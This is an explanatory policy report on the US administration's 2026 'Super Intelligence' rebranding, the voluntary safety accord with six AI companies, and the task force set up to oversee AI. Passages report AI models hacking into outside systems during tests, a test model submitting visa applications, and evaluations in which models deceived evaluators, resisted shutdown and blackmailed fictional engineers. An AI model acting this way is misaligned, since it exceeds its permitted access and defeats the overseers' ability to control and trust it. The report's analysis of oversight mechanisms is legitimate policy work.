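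These examples are fairly harmless, and researchers may well have chosen the project names before the order. A more serious problem is that the new official term already had a different meaning. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities. A reader who knows the industry's usage could think the agency wanted a system smarter than humans, when it may only have wanted software that analyses video.

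The same confusion could affect legislation. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant a technology that may not exist yet. As the administration uses the term, he was asking for a ban on all AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wanted to keep the distinction. He predicted that Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a model that had reached, or was close to reaching, "the high bar of super intelligence".

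The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one telling state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. A company could then bid for a federal contract to supply SI while reporting to California on the safety of the same product as AI. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, warned that federal terms might also diverge from international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. Lawyers can manage these differences with a glossary entry as long as the definitions match. That would be harder if Kratsios proposed a definition of SI that covered different systems.

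Trump treated the name partly as a matter of loyalty. He called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and in October he criticised The Wall Street Journal for doing so. The order binds only the executive branch, so newspapers and companies could use either term, but some executives switched anyway. Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" on X, using "fka" for "formerly known as". Giella reports that on 4 December Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for some care.

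### What the companies promised

The September accord, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was a page of text and a page of signatures. Besides Trump, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

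1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
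4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They did not promise to slow down, although several had called for that two weeks earlier.

The arrangement resembles the way large banks manage financial risk, in which traders, risk managers, auditors and directors all check one another. But government supervisors can also inspect and punish a bank, and the accord has no equivalent. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government.

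Microsoft did not sign, even though it had released seven models of its own in June, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 3, 2026* (2026). Nvidia signed, but it mainly supplies chips to the other signatories, so a promise about training advanced models affects it less.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He apparently meant that the executives had given their word to him and to the public, and that breaking it would be dishonourable but not illegal. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the document to "a constitution". The comparison is too strong, because courts can enforce a constitution even against people who no longer agree with it.

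### The case for the accord, and the lack of enforcement

The administration preferred self-policing to regulation. At the same event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks said afterwards that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Zuckerberg also stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

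The best argument for the accord is its speed. Trump got six competitors to accept the same list of controls ten days after his post about the AI Force, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. A common list also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, because a company that pays for outside audits can worry less that its rivals are saving the money. The accord also directly addresses intrusions like those disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models had all got into outside systems during tests.

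It is less clear that these layers would have stopped the intrusions. Irregular, the outside firm involved in Anthropic's tests, missed the open internet connection, but it was supplying the test environment, not auditing it. An auditor looking only for mistakes would have had a better chance of finding the connection if the company had let it see everything. As Mascellino describes it, the accord's third layer calls for an outside assessment but does not guarantee anything like the permanent access that Amodei had promised evaluators.

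The accord also depends on executives who listen to bad news. On the day they signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu mentions that report alongside the accord. If the report is accurate, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, but its leaders didn't heed them. The fourth layer is the most relevant remedy, because a board committee that hears directly from the safety staff can overrule a chief executive. It will do so only if its members are independent and willing to delay a profitable product.

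The accord specifies no consequences for a company that breaks it. Amodei himself called it only "a start". The accord also does not require the companies to publish the audits, so it does not resolve the advocacy groups' complaint about voluntary commitments.

Existing law might make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission has often used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. If a signatory advertised independent audits but never commissioned any, the commission could have a case. A company that commissioned a superficial audit would be much harder to pursue, because the accord sets no standard for audit quality.

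Open Magazine reported that Washington was considering turning the accord's measures into law, but the accord says only that legislation may eventually make sense, a passage Basu described as vague. Trump's position had softened slightly since he called a smart president the only guardrail AI needs. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, which Inside the Suits quotes, he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country "in a deep second position".

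The accord mattered for the AI Force because it left part of the search for "BAD" to the companies, which were to check their own models.

### The civilian bodies already at work

The administration launched the similarly named US Tech Force in December 2025, nine months before the AI Force proposal. It was meant to bring engineers into federal agencies for two years, as Johnivan (2025) describes in *Trump’s New Tech Force to Consist of ‘Elite Corps of Engineers’*. The Office of Personnel Management, under Scott Kupor, handles applications and technical tests, and the agencies make the final choice. Johnivan expected annual pay of between $150,000 and $200,000, which is high for government work but far less than a leading AI company might offer.

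Engineers who finish their two years can look for jobs with the programme's partner companies. Johnivan's list of partners includes all the companies that signed the accord except Anthropic, five of the six. The prospect of such a job is a reasonable reward for an engineer who modernises payment systems at the Treasury. It would be a problem in an AI Force that investigated developers, because an engineer hoping to join OpenAI the next year would have a reason to treat the company leniently.

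The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping users hack or make biological weapons. It relies on agreements with developers and cannot compel them to submit a model. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the administration renamed it, dropping the word "safety", and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

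Some lawmakers wanted to establish the centre in statute, which would make it harder for a later commerce secretary to close or rename it. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on the centre, as well as sections on transparency, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

Trump's December 2025 order called for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, not to look for "BAD". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes that order as a way to protect "American AI innovation", so the task force's legal work is meant to promote the industry.

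By December the Justice Department also had a Super Intelligence Task Force, which had issued guidance for companies on compliance. Giella, reporting on the confusion over names, credited that guidance to the task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but the announcement she cited came from the Justice Department. She had apparently confused the two bodies because of their names. It is unclear whether the department had renamed its litigation team or created another one. A separate body is more likely, because advising companies on compliance is quite different from suing states.

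Two White House bodies give advice but cannot investigate companies: Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, and the president's science and technology council, which brings in outsiders. Zuckerberg, a council member, also signed the accord.

In a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, four days after Trump's post, Kratsios opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation, according to Wiley's summary. He also pointed to American efforts already under way on model testing, cybersecurity coordination and law enforcement against harmful uses, which a listener could have taken for a description of what the AI Force would do.

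### The June directive and the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

In June 2026 Trump signed a National Security Presidential Memorandum, a directive to the armed forces and intelligence agencies about their use of AI. According to the White House fact sheet, the memorandum requires them to adopt the most advanced models quickly, buy from several suppliers and build secure computing facilities. It also calls for a reserve of outside experts and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration.

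Most of this is about using AI, but the directive also sets some limits. It calls for systems that people can control, keeps commanders accountable for them, and requires the defence secretary to update the department's rules on autonomy in weapons. The fact sheet also rules out "unlawful surveillance against the American people", which is weaker than it may sound because such surveillance is already illegal.

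One provision requires suppliers to get approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This could prevent a navigation tool from being shut off mid-operation because its maker had changed its terms. But it could also delay a developer that had found a dangerous flaw and wanted to withdraw the model at once. The government would then be overruling a company's caution, which is nearly the opposite of policing the company.

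The Pentagon's main AI office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the department set up in 2022 to combine several data and AI teams. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, in line with Trump's order. Cameron Stanley heads the office.

The Super Intelligence Office helps the armed forces use data and AI. It is more than four years older than Trump's post and is separate from both the proposed AI Force and Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. It is not responsible for the growth of the industry or for crimes committed with chatbots. These bodies are easy to confuse because the renaming order put "Super Intelligence" in the names of both old and new offices.

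### Who did what

The table includes the accord and the two June measures, though they are not bodies, because they assigned work. "Police" means acting against harm, "promote" means helping the industry grow, and "use" means putting AI to work inside government.

| Body or measure | Form | Head | Legal basis | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Hiring programme | Scott Kupor, Office of Personnel Management | Existing hiring law | Use |
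| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Office in the Commerce Department | Howard Lutnick, as Commerce Secretary | The department's existing powers | Promote, with voluntary testing |
| AI Litigation Task Force | Team of Justice Department lawyers | The Attorney General | Executive order, December 2025 | Promote |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House office | Michael Kratsios | Act of Congress, 1976 | Promote |
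| President's science and technology council | Advisory council | Michael Kratsios and David Sacks | Executive order, 2025 | Promote |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Executive order | The Attorney General, for prosecutions | The president's existing powers | Police and promote |
| National security directive, June 2026 | Presidential memorandum | Heads of the agencies it covers | The president's existing powers | Use |
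| Super Intelligence Office | Pentagon office | Cameron Stanley | The defence secretary's existing powers | Use |
| September accord | Voluntary agreement | None | None | Police, by the companies themselves |

More bodies worked on promoting AI than on any other part of AI policy. Besides those in the table, the State Department had Pax Silica, and the Energy Department was funding research through its Genesis Mission. An AI Force devoted to growth could have helped these bodies work together or pressed a slow agency to approve a power line, but others were already doing most of the promotional work.

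Existing programs also covered recruitment. The Tech Force was hiring for civilian agencies, the Pentagon had its War Force, and the June directive added a reserve of experts. The first two hire people for only two years, which leaves some room for a permanent corps. Within the armed forces, the Super Intelligence Office was already responsible for spreading AI.

The Attorney General was responsible for prosecuting criminals who use AI. The order of 2 June also required the White House budget office to look for grants that could pay for AI tools to find software flaws, according to PRIA's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development*. Testing of advanced models was split between the Commerce Department's centre and the agencies that the order told to measure hacking ability. That division might have caused disputes, but the larger weakness was that developers could decline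 to take part.

No federal body was specifically responsible for investigating a developer after its own model had caused harm. The Federal Trade Commission could take some of these cases and the Justice Department others, but both depended largely on developers to report themselves, as Anthropic had. No official was responsible for checking whether the six signatories kept the accord. An AI Force could have started on both jobs with a small staff of engineers and lawyers, by collecting incident reports and asking to see the audits. To force an unwilling company to hand them over, it would have needed a new law or the help of an agency with subpoena power.

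## What did the AI Force become?

On Sunday 4 October 2026, fifteen days after he promised an AI Force, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Truth Social. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. The Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that the group would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

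The new body is a task force of officials who kept their existing jobs. It is not a military branch, and Michael is the only one of its four leaders who works at the Pentagon.

### Was this the promised AI Force?

The AI Force almost certainly became the Super Intelligence Force. The name is good evidence, because five days earlier Trump had ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which turns "AI Force" into "Super Intelligence Force".

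In *President Donald Trump announces creation of ‘Super Intelligence Force’ AI task force*, a report for ABC News, Chang (2026) also connected the AI Force with the Super Intelligence Force. She called the post of 4 October a formal announcement and recalled that Trump had said in September that he would create "an AI task force". Trump did not use the words "task force" in the September passages that reporters quoted, so she was describing his earlier promise in terms of what it later became. The Associated Press attributed the new name to Trump's rebranding of AI and did not mention the AI Force.

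The mission had changed, at least on paper. In the passages Chang quotes, Trump no longer compares the body to the Space Force or talks of looking for "BAD". He gives it the task of coordinating the government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would also "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". Both September aims remain, but the second is vaguer. Looking for "BAD" at least implied an investigation, whereas almost any policy can be described as protecting people's interests.

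Trump named the groups the task force would deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and AI companies. This was a wider range of groups than in the September post, which had mostly addressed the industry.

The decision seems to have come together quickly. On 29 September, Gold found it unclear whether a czar and a task force were on the White House's list of AI priorities. By 3 October, The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Clayton about the task force. The White House did not immediately answer ABC's questions about the task force's objectives.

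### The charter and the 120-day deadline

The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted a charter. Adopting the charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On that account, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement instead would give 1 February.

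By the end of that period, the group must assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. According to Wasinger and Yang's (2026) opinion piece in The Hill, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, the recommendations may cover how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds to them.

In an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Kupor said the president's instructions were that the government must not hold up innovation and that the country must stay ahead while finding a safe way forward. More bluntly, he said that "we need to win". In this account, safety is a condition on how the United States wins, not a possible reason to slow down.

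Clayton was a little more open to new laws than Trump had been in September. He told The Wall Street Journal that the task force would examine current law and discuss what Congress might do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on a White House account, that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

A charter can divide up work and set deadlines, but it cannot give officials legal powers that Congress has not granted. The group can therefore recommend that every developer be required to report incidents, but it cannot impose that requirement itself.

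### Who will assess the risks

At the same meeting the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's council of science and technology advisers. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

The third area, "model control," presumably means keeping AI systems from acting against their makers' instructions. Trump had called this danger a hoax a month earlier, but his task force was now asking for a study of it.

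The choice of author is less reassuring. David Sacks co-chairs the council, and Curi counts him among the officials who are wary of new regulation and of any slowdown in development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is a member. The council can fairly say that it needs people who understand the technology, but a finding that companies cannot reliably control their models would be awkward for Zuckerberg at least.

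The council's report may be easier for the public to see than the task force's advice. A 1972 law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings and make their documents available. The law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the task force can meet in private and give its recommendations only to Trump.

### What each leader can do

Since the group has no powers of its own, its strength depends on what the four leaders can do from their regular jobs.

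| Leader | Regular job | What the job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Secret information about foreign threats, and authority to coordinate the spy agencies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Subpoenas, compulsory questionnaires and lawsuits over deceptive or unfair practices |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Research programmes and influence over military AI contracts |
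| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring rules and recruitment of engineers |

Ferguson has by far the most useful powers for policing AI companies. The FTC can order firms to answer detailed questions without first suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025, under Ferguson, it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It could likewise ask every large developer how often its models had entered outside systems, and publish a summary of the answers. This would help outsiders, who mostly learn about such incidents when a company chooses to disclose them.

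Ferguson's record also shows how the task force's two aims can conflict within one office. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission cancelled its order, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI innovation. His appointment therefore does not by itself mean stricter enforcement, though he might still act firmly against a developer whose model broke into a hospital's computers, because a break-in is a more obvious injury than the possible misuse of a tool.

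Michael and Kupor were both on Curi's September list of possible czars. Kupor said his first task would be to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, which has little to do with his powers over hiring.

None of the four leaders works at the Justice Department or the Commerce Department, although Clayton was a federal prosecutor before he became intelligence director. This is surprising because Trump had said in September that the justice system would deal with "BAD", and the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Commerce also runs the voluntary reviews of new models, which Curi's sources said had by then covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The task force can ask either department for help, but its leaders cannot order a prosecution or an export restriction.

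### A financial regulator turned intelligence chief

Clayton is a lawyer who has worked mostly on finance. He was a partner at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. He became the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 2025. The Senate Intelligence Committee held his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job on 15 July 2026, so he had been in that job for less than three months when Trump gave him responsibility for AI as well.

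Two cases from Clayton's time at the SEC involved people he now has to deal with. In 2018 the commission sued Elon Musk for tweeting that he had secured funding to take Tesla, his car company, private. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, paid $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of its users' data. Clayton had some experience of confronting powerful technology companies, but both cases were about what they told investors, not the safety of their products.

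His background shows in how he talks about AI. He told The Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and cited the risk models that financial firms developed with the SEC and the Federal Reserve. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards.

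American stockbrokers have had such bodies for decades, under a 1938 law. The current one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is private, but it writes rules, inspects its members and fines them. It works because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the SEC must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a company that broke its standards, but the company could keep operating as before.

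Antitrust law is another difficulty. Courts have given the securities bodies some protection from antitrust suits because a federal agency supervises them closely. AI companies that agreed to delay dangerous models would not have that protection, and in September AI subscribers sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. If Clayton wants self-regulation to include anything as costly as a delay, he will probably need an act of Congress. Trump said in September that he could do without new rules of that kind.

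Clayton lacks technical experience, but his job as director of national intelligence may have prepared him for the task. He has to coordinate 18 organisations, about half of which belong to the Pentagon, and he commands few of them directly. An AI czar faces much the same problem in coordinating the departments. Curi reports that people expected Clayton to bring cohesion to the task force, as he does with the intelligence agencies.

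### Should an intelligence chief run domestic AI policy?

Most AI policy concerns questions such as what a company may sell to a school, who pays for a power line, or whether a chatbot gives safe advice to a teenager, which have little to do with spying. An intelligence director is used to working in secret and looking abroad for danger. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the United States had to be first in AI because coming second would increase the risks "particularly from our adversaries". That concern is natural for someone in his position, but it might lead him to underestimate harm that begins inside an American company.

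Privacy is a more specific worry. AI companies hold their customers' conversations, which can be as revealing as letters to a doctor or lawyer. If a company reports that somebody tricked its model into explaining how to make a weapon, the report may include what that person typed. A 1981 executive order restricts how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about American citizens and companies, but the agencies may collect information with the consent of the person concerned. A company can consent to handing over its own records, but whether it can consent for its customers is debatable. The task force could reduce the danger by removing customers' names from incident reports before sending them to a civilian agency.

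There are also sensible reasons for the choice. Foreign governments want to steal the most advanced American models, and the intelligence agencies are well placed to detect attempts. The director coordinates those agencies rather than conducting surveillance himself, and Clayton leads this group alongside a consumer protection official. Because the Senate confirmed him, its committees can call him to testify more easily than they could a czar on the White House staff. He does not face the 130-day limit that ended Sacks's tenure, although he must also oversee the intelligence community.

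On balance, the appointment is easier to defend for a 120-day review than as a permanent arrangement. If the task force recommended a lasting system for overseeing AI companies, most of that oversight would fit better in a civilian agency, with the spy agencies supplying warnings.

Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, set out priorities for Clayton, including self-regulation, talks between the United States and China, and the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight security is a useful addition because the September accord relies on controls inside the developer, and a board committee that can block a model's release cannot recall the model once others have copied it. Talks with China would fit Clayton's foreign focus, though Bessent, who deals with Chinese leaders on economic matters, might be better placed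 to hold them.

### The two camps inside the group

Curi found that the task force had brought the administration's rival factions together but had not resolved their disagreement. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael were more worried that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among the leading developers. Kupor denied that there was a serious split, saying there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else".

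At first, the group reported to Wiles as well as Trump, which slightly favoured oversight. When she later left her post, supporters of oversight lost an ally who controlled much of what reached the president.

Kupor opposed a new law because AI changes too fast. He argued that legislators who assumed "a static set of knowledge" would write rules with unintended consequences. This is a good argument against putting technical limits into a statute, such as a ban on models above a certain size, which might be meaningless two years later. It is much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents or let inspectors in, because neither depends on how a model works. Congress could write the duty into law and let an agency update the details. Kupor was not against all rules, since he suggested that the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

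He and other officials also thought self-policing was more effective than critics assumed. They argued that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. A company that sells shares must not mislead investors about anything important. Once an auditor has told the directors that the safety controls do not work, they can no longer plead ignorance. If the company keeps telling investors that the controls are sound, shareholders can sue and the SEC can impose a fine. By this reasoning, directors who fear these consequences will get the controls fixed.

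The Facebook case supports the theory up to a point. The company had described the misuse of data as only a possibility when it knew the misuse had already happened, and an AI developer could easily make the same mistake about a model that breaks into other people's computers. But the settlement came about four years after Facebook learned of the misuse, and $100 million was roughly half a day of the company's revenue at the time. Securities law also exists to protect investors, so it does nothing for a small firm whose records a model has deleted, and a developer can harm many outsiders without lowering its own share price. The threat was also incomplete in October because Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to sell shares to the public.

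### October: a warning and a reporting system

In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to Stan, the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The task force therefore began with the behaviour of a developer's own model, not with criminals who use AI. Trump had not specified in his September post which of the two he meant by "BAD".

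The warning named no penalty, but a company would have been unwise to ignore it. Ferguson's commission could investigate, Michael's department could buy from other companies, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could have models withdrawn within days. This sort of pressure is quick and flexible, but it doesn't tell companies how late a notification has to be before it counts as "delayed".

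The leaders then divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the September accord. Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton told CNBC the next day that the meeting had also set up protocols and various committees (Reuters, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026).

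A reporting system is probably the most practical thing the group could build in 120 days, because so many of the other problems arise when officials and victims don't know what has happened. Its success will depend on whether companies trust the people who receive the reports. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Companies would have much less reason to trust the AI system, which would start with a warning about what the government will not tolerate and whose designer, Michael, had fought publicly with Anthropic earlier in the year. A promise of leniency for prompt and honest reports would help, provided it did not cover recklessness or concealment.

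### November: a second task force with almost the same name

On 6 November, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had started a unit to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". The unit is easy to confuse with Clayton's group, but its mission is closer to the other meaning of "BAD", people who misuse AI.

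Together the two bodies cover more of Trump's September promise than either alone. Clayton's group deals with the developers and coordinates policy, and the Justice Department has the prosecutors that Clayton's leadership team lacks. The division makes sense if the two share information. For example, a report to Michael's system about a hacker who has jailbroken a model would be most useful to a prosecutor.

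### December: dates for the accord

On Thursday 3 December the leaders of Clayton's task force met representatives of the six companies that had signed the accord. They agreed on deadlines for its four main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* was based on the White House's own account of the meeting.

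The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review how well they follow the accord. These dates come from IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Semafor report. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) also gives January dates for the control standards and the board reviews.

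Semafor thought the meeting added heft to the agreement, and it did make the promises easier to check. The accord had no dates before 3 December, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, so nobody could have said that a company was late. From 1 January, a reporter or senator can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. Faisal also notes that the accord still has no penalty for missing a date.

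The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Auditors hired early could help write better standards, but they would then be judging their own work. A bigger problem is that the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new internal controls must monitor. A company could meet all four deadlines with controls that monitor for biological weapons but miss a model that gets out of a test and into someone's database.

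The task force's 120 days also end only twelve days after the January deadlines, so before it reports it can find out whether the committees exist but will have little time to judge whether they work.

Wasinger and Yang urge the task force to build a last-resort defence in case such controls fail. They see little prospect of anyone resolving the argument between safety and innovation. They cite controlled tests in which advanced models tried to deceive their evaluators, resisted being shut down and blackmailed fictional engineers. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary use. But the summer's intrusions reached real companies, so the concern is harder to dismiss. Four officials with other jobs could not build such a defence by February, but they could recommend one. Michael's office would be a plausible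 place to start the research if Congress funded it.
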